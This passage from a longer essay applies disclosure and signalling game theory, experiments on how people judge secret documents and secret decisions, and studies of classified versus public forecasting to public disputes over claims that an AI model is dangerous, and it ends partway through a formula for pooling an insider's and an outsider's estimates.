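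Disclosure may also harm the speaker, perhaps because rivals would learn a trade secret. Suppose this harm lowers the speaker's payoff from publishing by k, on the same scale. A speaker at the borderline strength t does equally well by publishing, which yields t − k, and by staying silent, which yields t/2, so t = 2k. If k is 0.1, speakers below 0.2 stay silent, and the audience values silence at 0.1. If k is 0.3, everyone below 0.6 stays silent, and the audience learns much less from silence. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye 1986) developed a theory of such selective disclosure by company managers, whereas earlier theories predicted full disclosure whenever managers could make credible announcements.

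### Believable excuses

Speakers who appeal to secret information usually say they are not allowed to publish it, and unravelling stops if that might be true. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price without changing its earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a manager is hiding a bad forecast or has none.

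The same reasoning covers a speaker who has evidence but may be unable to release it. Let q be the chance that the speaker could release the evidence, and t the audience's estimate of its strength after hearing nothing. Two groups stay silent. The speakers who cannot release anything have evidence of average strength, 0.5. The others could publish but have evidence weaker than t, so silence flatters them, and their evidence averages t/2. The audience's estimate must match the average across both groups:

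t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q·t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t]

This rearranges to:

q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

| Chance that the speaker could release the evidence (q) | Audience's estimate after silence (t) | Share of silent speakers who are hiding weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

A believable excuse makes silence less damning. A speaker who could publish evidence worth only 0.1 but stays silent gets credit for 0.24 if the audience thinks that 90% of speakers are free to publish, and for 0.41 if it thinks that half are. Speakers with weak evidence therefore have a motive to invent excuses, or to arrange real ones in advance by classifying a document or signing a confidentiality agreement. This hurts honest speakers. An official who truly may not release evidence worth 0.8 gets the same 0.24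 or 0.41, and so should welcome any procedure that confirms the excuse.

If the audience knew for certain that the speaker could not publish, q would be 0 and the estimate would be 0.5, the same as before the speaker fell silent. A court ruling that a document is properly classified therefore removes a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence that the speaker's claim is true.

Governments can fairly reply that the strongest evidence is often the most dangerous to publish. Suppose that half of all speakers are barred from publishing their evidence, which has an average strength of 0.7, and the other half are free to publish evidence that averages 0.5. The average across all speakers is then 0.6, and the estimate after silence is 0.55. Silence never raises the estimate in this model, because the speakers who publish always have stronger evidence than the silent average. But here it lowers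 the estimate by only 0.05, compared with 0.09 when both groups' evidence averages 0.5, and proof that the speaker could not publish would raise the estimate to 0.7. This argument applies much better to a working jailbreak or a spy's identity than to a lawyer's privileged memo.

The value of q also depends on what the outsider asks for. An official who cannot publish a classified report can usually show it to a cleared reviewer in another agency. The official is far more likely to be able to do that than to publish, so refusing an independent reviewer should count against a speaker more than refusing the press. And q rises when an excuse expires, as Anthropic's did once it had a filter against the June jailbreak.

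### Evidence that the speaker picked

Speakers can usually disclose some of what they know and withhold the rest. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. In one version of the game he reports only the favorable ones, so the buyer hears filtered evidence.

The value of filtered evidence depends on how much the speaker had to choose from. Suppose a company announces that its new system passed three safety tests. A safe system passes each test 80% of the time, an unsafe one 40% of the time, and an outsider initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

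| What the company did | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's belief that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ran three tests and reported all of them | 8 | 89% |
| Ran ten tests and picked three passes to report | 1.2 | 55% |
| Ran ten tests and reported every pass | 0.004 | 0.4% |

The announcement is true and identical in all three cases. In the second case it is weak evidence of safety, because 83% of unsafe systems would also pass at least three of ten tests. In the third it is a very bad sign, because the system must have failed the other seven tests. The outsider needs to know how many tests the company ran and how it chose which to report. A company can normally disclose both without revealing what the tests contained. The same questions apply to an agency that reads a hundred transcripts of an AI system's output and describes the worst one.

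Sometimes an outsider can check only part of the evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out how to use a single check well. A speaker asks a listener to accept a request that depends on two facts, each with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener should accept only if the values add up to at least 1, but can verify just one of them.

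A listener who ignores the speaker can check either fact and accept if it is at least 1/2, which leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets the speaker choose which fact to show, and accepts only if it is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to one in six, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. The threshold has to be higher because the speaker will always show the better fact, and keeping it at 1/2 would return the error rate to a quarter. The higher threshold does reject some deserving speakers, such as one whose facts are both worth 0.6.

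In other cases the listener should choose at random what to check. Suppose a speaker makes three yes-or-no claims, each as likely to be true as false, and deserves acceptance if at least two are true. The listener asks the speaker to name two true claims and checks one of them at random. The listener can err only when exactly one claim is true, and then does so half the time. This gives an overall error rate of about 19%, compared with 25% under the best rule that doesn't use randomness. Random checking also helps when no single fact means much alone, as when a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other and the judge has time to investigate only one.

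An assessor with staff-like access to an AI company may have time to reproduce only one of its results. If the company claims a good overall record, the assessor can let it present its best result and hold that result to a high standard. If the company claims that several safeguards all work, the assessor should first make it commit to its answer on each one, then pick one at random to check.

In games with two facts, the best rule for a listener who can check only one errs at most a third of the time. If d is the share of requests that deserve acceptance, a listener who rejects everything errs with probability d, and one who checks a random fact errs with probability at most (1 − d)/2. The smaller of these never exceeds 1/3. But the listener in all these games knows which facts matter. Checking one of the facts a speaker lists can't uncover a failed test that the speaker left out.

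### Reputation over repeated claims

A speaker who will need the audience's trust again has something to lose by misleading it now. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge them only by what the speaker does. Speakers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes the situations in which they benefit from using that credibility to mislead the listener.

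Suppose that being believed is worth 1 unit a year to an agency, and that the agency values each year at 90% of the one before. Its future credibility is then worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + ..., or 9 in total. The agency will tell the truth when a lie would gain it less than 9, and lie when the gain is more than 9. A long record of accuracy on small matters can't distinguish this agency from a perfectly honest one, because both would produce it. Citizens tend to hear appeals to secret information when a great deal is at stake, which is when such a record is least reassuring. A record from occasions when the speaker had as much to gain from lying is much stronger evidence of honesty.

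The sum is also smaller when the speaker has little time left in the job. For an official with two years left, it is 1.7 instead of 9.

Concern for reputation keeps speakers honest only if the audience eventually learns what was true. Otherwise, it can distort the reports even of a speaker who has no stake in the decision. In a simple example, half of all inspectors are good and are right 90% of the time, while the others guess. The public believes that a certain AI system is 90% likely to be dangerous. If an inspector reports danger, the public should put the chance that the inspector is good at 62%. If the inspector reports that the system is safe, that chance is only 26%, because the public mostly attributes the surprising report to incompetence. An inspector who cares about future work then has a reason to report danger whatever the secret file contains. If the file is later opened and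 shows that the system was safe, the chance of being good is 64% for an inspector who reported it as safe and 17% for one who reported danger. A fixed date for releasing the file therefore affects what inspectors report years earlier.

### Agreeing without seeing the evidence

In principle, an honest speaker does not need to show any evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

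A person's stated belief can stand in for the evidence behind it. Suppose an official and an outsider both start at 50% that an AI system is dangerous. The official reads a secret report with a likelihood ratio of 9 and announces a belief of 90%. The outsider, who has separate public evidence with a ratio of 1/3, infers the 9 from the 90%, multiplies the two ratios, and gets odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If the outsider announces 25%, the belief based on the public evidence alone, the official can do the same calculation and also reach 75%, so the two agree even though the outsider has not read the report.

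The calculation fails if the official and the outsider started with different estimates. An official who thought the system was 90% likely to be dangerous before reading the report, and still thinks so afterwards, has learned nothing about the danger from it, so the announcement of 90% has a likelihood ratio of 1. Outsiders would do better to ask officials how much the secret evidence changed their estimate than how sure they are, though few officials will admit that it barely changed.

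Conflicting interests make it harder to learn from an official's announcement than different starting beliefs do. If the official gains from a ban and would announce 90% after any report, outsiders cannot infer the evidence from the figure. Aumann's conditions fail because the outsider knows only what the official announces, not what the official believes. The exchange is then cheap talk, and the limits that Crawford and Sobel found apply. Two parties with a stake in the outcome who keep disagreeing in public, as the government and Anthropic did in June, need not be irrational, since at least one of them may be announcing something other than its belief.

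### Honest mistakes and divided institutions

In cheap-talk and disclosure games, speakers know how strong their evidence is, so the only danger is that they will misrepresent it. Real speakers also misread evidence in good faith. Suppose an agency never lies, and its analysts raise the alarm about 90% of dangerous AI systems and 30% of harmless ones. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 43%. Heavier penalties for lying would not raise that figure, but showing the analysts' report to critics might, since they could catch mistakes. Much of the June dispute was about how to read the evidence, since both sides accepted that the Amazon report was real.

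The games also assume that each speaker has a single bias, b. But a ministry or company contains analysts, lawyers, press officers and executives who want different things, so no single value of b describes it. Its announcements may be whatever they could all accept. Doubts can also disappear as a report moves up through an organization, without anyone deciding to deceive. If an analyst's caveat has to pass through three layers of management, and each keeps it 70% of the time, it reaches the public statement about a third of the time.

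Internal disagreement can also help outsiders. People who think their institution is misusing a secret can object, resign or talk to reporters, so an unfounded appeal to secrecy becomes harder to sustain as more people see the secret information. Unnamed sources, not the government's letter, revealed the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos. Outsiders still have to ask who gained from that disclosure, because officials also leak to strengthen a case they cannot make openly.

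## Experiments on how people respond to secrecy

In the disclosure models, speakers end up revealing what they know because the audience assumes the worst about anything they withhold. Real audiences are often less suspicious, and in some experiments people thought better of a document when they believed officials had once kept it secret.

### The secrecy heuristic

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested whether Americans treat secrecy as a sign of quality. According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research, they began by recruiting 97 people online to play State Department advisers. Each participant read one good fact and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the US should support that politician. Some learned that the bad fact was secret and the good one public,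 while the others learned the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 when the bad fact was secret and 3.01 when the good fact was. This 0.48 gap comes from moving the secret label from one fact to the other, so labeling a single fact secret probably shifted support by about half as much.

The researchers then gave 56 students at the University of Colorado two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The papers took opposite sides on whether the US should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The researchers described one of the two, chosen at random, as previously classified. The Council's paper scored 8 out of 11 with the label and 6.89 without it.

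*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reported average scores across both papers of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public. If the two groups of students were the same size, these figures imply that the secret label did not raise the score of the State Department's paper, which was about 6.9 with the label and 7.0 without it. Perhaps the label raises scores only for a body that people already associate with important secrets. With some 28 students in each group, the difference between the papers could also be due to chance.

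In the last experiment, people read a real 1978 memo by members of the Council about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. According to the researchers' account, excerpted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), those who believed the memo had once been secret found it more useful, important and accurate than those who believed it had always been public. They also judged the Council's decisions wiser. Richey adds that ratings of the information and of the decision had a correlation of 0.41. The secrecy label therefore also improved people's opinion of the decision, although a decision based on a good source can still be wrong.

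The words were identical, so the labels alone produced the gaps. It is less clear whether the readers made a mistake. Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on bias in intelligence analysis, objected in a comment on Richey's article that nobody had shown it was wrong to trust secret reports more than public ones. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their reports.

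A "classified" label can carry information about a report's quality. Suppose officials classify 60% of strong reports and 30% of weak ones. The label then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should raise a reader's confidence that a report is strong from 50% to 67%. If officials instead classify 90% of strong reports and 80% of weak ones, that confidence should rise only to 53%. There is some reason to expect the second pattern, since people may overclassify documents to make them seem important.

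The students could also read the papers themselves, so the label should have added little. An outsider facing an appeal to secret information sees only the label. Even a sensible person would then rely on it more, and so would be harmed more if officials used it loosely.

### Why people still object to secret decisions

Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked 2,575 members of a representative German panel to rate an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half rated a trade agreement and half an environmental one. Within each half, everyone read about the same likely benefit and drawback. Some heard nothing about the negotiations. Others heard either that the negotiators had published every proposal online immediately or that the public had no access until the talks were over.

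Among people who heard nothing about the process, 76% rated the environmental agreement favorably and 44% the trade agreement. Secrecy lowered those shares by about 20 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Openness raised support for the trade agreement by 11 points but not for the environmental one, which was already popular. Juhl and Hilpert suggest that people rate secret agreements lower because fewer outsiders had a chance to catch bad clauses, though their experiment could not test that explanation directly.

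Myrick (2020), *Why So Secretive?*, found that the Americans surveyed cared less about secrecy than about results. Myrick ran three survey experiments, each with 1,000 US adults. Participants read about two imaginary crises abroad, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government intervened publicly in one crisis and secretly in the other. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7, learned whether the operation had worked, and then rated it again.

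| What the experiment added | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US sent either troops or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Some people read that over 80% of the public opposed interfering | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Military experts agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

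Myrick randomly assigned whether operations succeeded, so people who read about a success had no better reason to accept the secrecy than people who read about a failure. Yet in the experiment with troops or money, participants rated a secret success about a point higher than an open failure. Secrecy lowered the government's rating most when it served no military purpose, which suggests that people consider what secrecy is for. *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, another experimental study, reports that even people who value transparency highly weigh it against the benefits they see in covert action.

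In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) varied the reason a government gave for negotiating in secret. Americans disliked secret talks in general, but they were more willing to accept them if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. An official who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a motive to cite sensitive information instead, so the stated reason is weak evidence unless somebody can check it. The White House withheld its framework for testing AI models both as classified material, a reason most people would probably accept, and as privileged internal communications, which may sound more like a wish to avoid criticism.

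People can rate secret information highly and still dislike secret decisions without contradicting themselves. A "secret" stamp suggests that an official thought the contents worth protecting, but a closed process means that outsiders can't catch a mistake or a bad bargain. When officials have more information that the public can't see, the public depends more on their honesty, so respect for the information and distrust of the process can grow together. The experiments also asked different questions. Travers and colleagues asked how good a document was and how wise a decision based on it was, whereas Juhl, Hilpert and Myrick asked what people thought of an agreement or operation that officials had hidden from the public.

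A speaker can choose which of these reactions to encourage. "We acted on classified intelligence" draws attention to the information, and "we decided this in private" draws attention to the process, though both may describe the same meeting. In June the government spoke of national security, while Protect Democracy spoke of "secret rules" when it sued over the testing framework. An outsider can test a claim by swapping the two phrases. If the claim seems much stronger in one wording, the difference comes from the wording.

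### Officials who won't give their names

An anonymous briefing, in which an official tells reporters part of a secret but refuses to be named, falls between full secrecy and full disclosure. The two experiments in *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), on nationally representative samples, found that anonymous messages can raise support for covert action more than named ones. People inferred from the anonymous messages that the policy was succeeding. Party loyalty did not explain the effect.

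This finding is a problem for the idea that reputation keeps speakers honest, because the public can't hold a false statement against an official it can't identify. Governments sometimes brief anonymously on purpose, but listeners may assume that an official who insists on anonymity is speaking without permission and so must be candid, as some are. Together with Myrick's results, the finding suggests that governments could win approval for a secret policy by having unnamed officials persuade people that it is working, since people forgive secrecy when a policy works. The reports of Chinese access to Mythos also came from unnamed sources, and probably deserved less weight than a named official's statement would have.

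None of these experiments asked about AI. Apart from the German one, they concern US foreign policy, and most participants judged invented cases in which they had nothing at stake. Travers and colleagues deliberately chose obscure arms sales because people already have opinions about familiar subjects, as another commenter on Schneier's blog noted. Many people have strong opinions about AI companies and the president, so a secrecy label would probably sway them less. Myrick expects people to criticize the other party's president for secrecy more than their own party's.

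The evidence for the secrecy heuristic also comes from a single team, which tested 97 people in one experiment and 56 in another. The heuristic might not apply to companies, since people may assume that a company hides things mainly to protect its profits. Researchers could test this at low cost by showing all participants the same incident report, telling half of them that the AI company had kept it confidential, and asking everyone how dangerous the model seems.

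### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested in the laboratory whether people treat silence as a bad sign. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it to the other, the receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so receivers should have been suspicious of silence, but many were not suspicious enough. Their stated beliefs contained the same error as their actions, so they had not simply chosen carelessly but believed the hidden information was better than it was.

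A simplified example shows how this error lets senders keep secrets. Suppose the sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If receivers respond to silence by guessing 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so the guess is one point too high on average. Receivers who learned this would lower their guess, and the unravelling would start.

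But receivers can learn only if they find out what the hidden numbers were. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Audiences for secret claims usually don't get it either, since a file may stay closed for decades.

The senders judged the receivers more accurately than the receivers judged them. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and those predictions were strongly related to how much the senders withheld. This should worry even an outsider who already distrusts silence, because speakers adjust to the average listener. When the public is trusting, empty appeals are more effective and so, presumably, more common, which means even a skeptic should give each appeal less weight.

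Nobody in the game could plead a classification rule, so the receivers had even more reason for suspicion than the public usually has.

### Conflicts of interest that everyone knows about

Outsiders who learn what a speaker stands to gain may still trust the speaker too much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that people did not discount advice from biased advisers enough, even when the advisers disclosed their conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Advisers felt morally freer to exaggerate once they had admitted the conflict, and they had a strategic reason to do so because they expected listeners to discount what they said. Cain and colleagues (2011) studied both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

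Suppose a jar holds $20 in coins, and an adviser with a clear view of it gains if a listener overvalues it. An adviser who doesn't disclose this interest says $24, and the listener takes off $1, ending $3 too high. An adviser who does disclose it says $28, and the listener takes off $4, ending $4 too high. The listener discounts the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

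In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars of this kind to study advisers with reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Such competition is scarce in disputes over secret information, because the public can't hire someone else to read a classified file the way a client who distrusts one lawyer can hire another.

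Researchers still disagree about how often disclosure backfires. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that some experiments find that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm, but they reply that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. It was not that clear in the June dispute, because Anthropic's first statement was incomplete but not false.

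## Whether people with secret information forecast better

People tend to rate a document more highly if they think it was once secret. If they are right to do so, people who can read secret files should predict events better than people who can't. Famous intelligence failures can't settle the question, because nobody keeps a list of the routine successes. Scored forecasts are a better test, since everyone answers the same questions and the answers can be checked against what happens.

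### The classified market and the public tournament

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a contract that pays a dollar implies a 60% chance. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. It drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before the funding ran out in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

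Over the same period IARPA, the agencies' research arm, ran a public forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers who had no access to secrets, put them in teams, and picked out the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

In 2015, Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues compared the classified market with the project on 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better and confident mistakes are penalized most. The classified market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

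Much of that gap probably came from how the forecasts were combined. The winning method took each volunteer's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 100%, an adjustment that market prices don't get. Pushing it this way makes sense when people have different evidence. If several forecasters each say 70% for different reasons, the group has reason to go above 70%, and squaring the odds, for example, gives 84%.

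A better test of whether secret information helps is to compare the two sides when both used the same method. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from a research consultancy, reports that the project's volunteers also traded in a prediction market, which did about as well as the classified one. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. On these questions, access to secret information seems to have improved forecasts little beyond what public information allowed.

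The scoring rule may also have favoured the volunteers. Goldstein's team averaged each question's daily scores, and a question such as "will this happen by June?" closes as soon as the event happens. An early forecast therefore counts for more if the event comes quickly. Take a two-day question with a 20% chance of the event on each day. The true chance at the start is 36%, but a forecaster gets the best expected score by starting at 47%. The project rewarded its volunteers under this rule, so they, unlike the classified traders, had a reason to forecast higher than they believed on such questions.

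The result also covers only a certain kind of question, because organizers needed events whose outcomes the public could see and on which volunteers could sensibly compete. Secret information might help far more in forecasting whether a particular jailbreak works. It is also unclear how much expertise the forecasters with classified access had in the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, pointed out that analysts specialize but the market let them trade on anything, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

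### Where "30% better" came from

The popular version of this finding, that top amateurs beat analysts with classified access by about 30%, is older than the study. David Ignatius reported it in November 2013 in The Washington Post's *More Chatter Than Needed*, citing a participant in the project. The 30% figure compared the "top forecasters" with the average analyst who could read intercepts.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler noted that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed by then. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and they suggest that Ignatius may have seen the previous year's results. Ruhl says somebody leaked the figure. Either way, the claim reached the public as an appeal to secret information, because readers could not see the data.

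Later writers attributed the claim to Goldstein's study. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it showed superforecasters beating analysts by roughly 30%. But the winning pool mixed a few dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers, and Good Judgment confirmed in 2022 that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. The study also didn't compare any individual superforecaster with any individual analyst.

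Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler defend a weaker version of the claim. A year later, a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the winning method, so they infer that it would presumably have beaten the classified market too. That is a fair inference about the superforecasters, but it doesn't show how the analysts would have done if someone had pooled their forecasts in the same sophisticated way.

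### Secret reports against the secret market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested whether the classified prediction market forecast more accurately than the agencies' own written reports. Everyone in this comparison had secret information, so it can't show how much that information improves forecasts, but it does show how well the experts who write about it forecast.

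One study compared a prediction market with 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the consensus of analysts from several agencies. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) by 0.302, and the reports' differed by 0.416.

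Neither figure is impressive. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been off by about 0.18. That comparison is a little unfair, because this measure rewards extreme answers and nobody knew beforehand how few events would occur. But the reports did greatly overestimate the chance of events happening. Readers took them to be giving 24 of the events a 60% to 80% chance, and only 8 of those occurred. Analysts may get more blame for missing a crisis than for raising a false alarm, and an outsider who hears that secret intelligence makes a danger "likely" should allow for overestimates.

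Not every agency has this problem. David Mandel, a Canadian researcher who studies intelligence analysis, and Alan Barnes found that the probabilities in Canadian intelligence reports matched events far more closely. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that the results were grounds for "cautious optimism".

Mandel (2019) also objected to the American comparison in *Too soon to tell*. The five readers gave their own forecasts before interpreting each report, and those forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the numbers they then assigned to the reports. Across the five, the accuracy of a reader's own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the reports as that reader interpreted them. In Mandel's view, the study had really compared the market with five people's opinions. Even a clear win for the market would have been hard to explain, since traders choose their questions and update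 whenever they like, while report writers work to an assigned topic and deadline.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| Classified market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before seeing the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after seeing the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, before they read the report, the five readers forecast as accurately as the market. Reading the report then cut their error by almost a quarter. That is the closest these studies come to direct evidence that a classified document helps, but it is weak evidence because, by Stastny and Lehner's count, readers' forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

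The improvement came from cases where readers moved their own forecasts away from the report's. This happened 37 times, and 32 of those changes were for the better. When readers moved towards the report's forecast, they got worse slightly more often than they got better. The reports' account of what was driving events seems to have been more useful than their conclusions. This is a problem for outsiders, because an official who appeals to a secret report normally passes on only the conclusion.

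The agencies still made little use of the market. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports in all the time it ran. Of the 25 people interviewed, 60% named bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, and 56% named decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities.

### Who saw AI progress coming

AI companies know things about their unreleased systems that nobody else does, so their leaders should forecast AI better than outsiders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that they roughly did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what leaders promised in six months would take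 six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

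An earlier follow-up to a forecasting tournament supports the same conclusion. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the scores AI reached on four tests by 2025, while experts had assigned 24.6%. Outsiders were sometimes closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the year's results. The survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, and its one bad miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where respondents were 20 percentage points too low. The June dispute over Fable 5 was also about hacking, so outsiders may need to correct their skepticism about secret claims of cyber capability more than their skepticism about other skills.

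AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a much worse record for company leaders. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September had come true, and three of the four misses came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The two tallies conflict less than they seem to, because the ledger covers the most prominent predictions and counts any that come true late as misses, whereas Todd's rule of thumb gives leaders up to an extra year. The ledger's standard is better for a regulator who has to act within six months.

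Scoring leaders' public remarks is a rough method. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that repeatedly asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters to make predictions, which could eventually show whether the industry members forecast better than the others on the same questions. Its fifth round, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary lost the nuance of the full report, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has a stake in the answer.

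Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current news, and combines the answers of several models. An outsider can therefore get a good forecast cheaply from public information, and then ask how much secret information could improve it.

### Why company leaders came closest

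Private knowledge is the obvious reason AI lab leaders might forecast better than outsiders. A leader who has watched an unreleased model pass a test can safely predict that models will pass it within six months. If that were the main cause, leaders' forecasts should be most accurate a few months ahead, and leaders should sometimes predict less progress than outsiders do, because they learn of their lab's failures first.

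Leaders also control some of what they predict. They set release dates and budgets, and they can train a model for a test they have said it will pass. "We will ship this by spring" is a plan as much as a forecast. If it turns out to be accurate, that is only weak evidence that the same person can judge how dangerous the product is.

Or AI company leaders may simply be optimists who lived through a fast period. People who found AI companies tend to believe in rapid progress, and they raise money by predicting it. Suppose a well-informed leader predicts rapid progress 90% of the time when it is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, while a pure optimist always predicts it. If a leader predicts rapid progress and it arrives, the likelihood ratio of informed leader to optimist is 0.9, which very slightly favors the optimist. If progress turns out slow instead, the ratio favors the optimist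 by 5 to 1. Only a correct prediction of a slow period can rule out pure optimism. Progress was fast throughout the 18 months Todd examined, so his results can't distinguish informed leaders from optimists, however many benchmarks he scored.

The leaders' slight overshoot looks like optimism, but their advantage in short-range forecasts is hard to explain without some inside knowledge or control. It is reasonable to give real weight to their forecasts of what their next models will be able to do. Their statements that a withheld model is dangerous have no comparable track record.

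### Insiders who bet

Prediction markets let insiders bet on what they know. In December 2025, a few accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total.

A winning bet doesn't by itself show that the bettor had inside information, since people bet on every date and somebody has to be right. A firmer case came in 2026, when OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the employee had used the company's confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, relaying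 Wired, adds that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. These are only suspected insider trades, because the firm relied on signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet.

The prediction markets had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets were a useful "signal". Fortune (2026) reported that in late March 2026 Polymarket banned bets based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by people who can influence the outcome. The ban is fairer to other bettors, but an outsider who only reads the price would rather have insiders in the market.

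A bet is more credible than a statement because the bettor loses money if the claim is false. But the amounts are small. When a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, a $3,250 stake can earn a $13,000 profit, and a company could afford to lose that stake to make a rumor look credible. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* notes that winnings on company contracts are smaller than those on politics or sports.

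The bigger limit on prediction markets is that a contract needs a public outcome to settle it, such as whether a model came out by December 13. Nobody could have settled a contract on whether Amazon's report showed Fable 5 to be dangerous. Markets therefore mostly reveal what insiders know about release dates, which their own company chose.

### Combining an insider's view with one's own

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and an insider who has seen the file says 60%. One standard way to combine them is to average their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds:

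pooled log-odds = (1 − w) × outsider's log-odds + w × insider's log-odds

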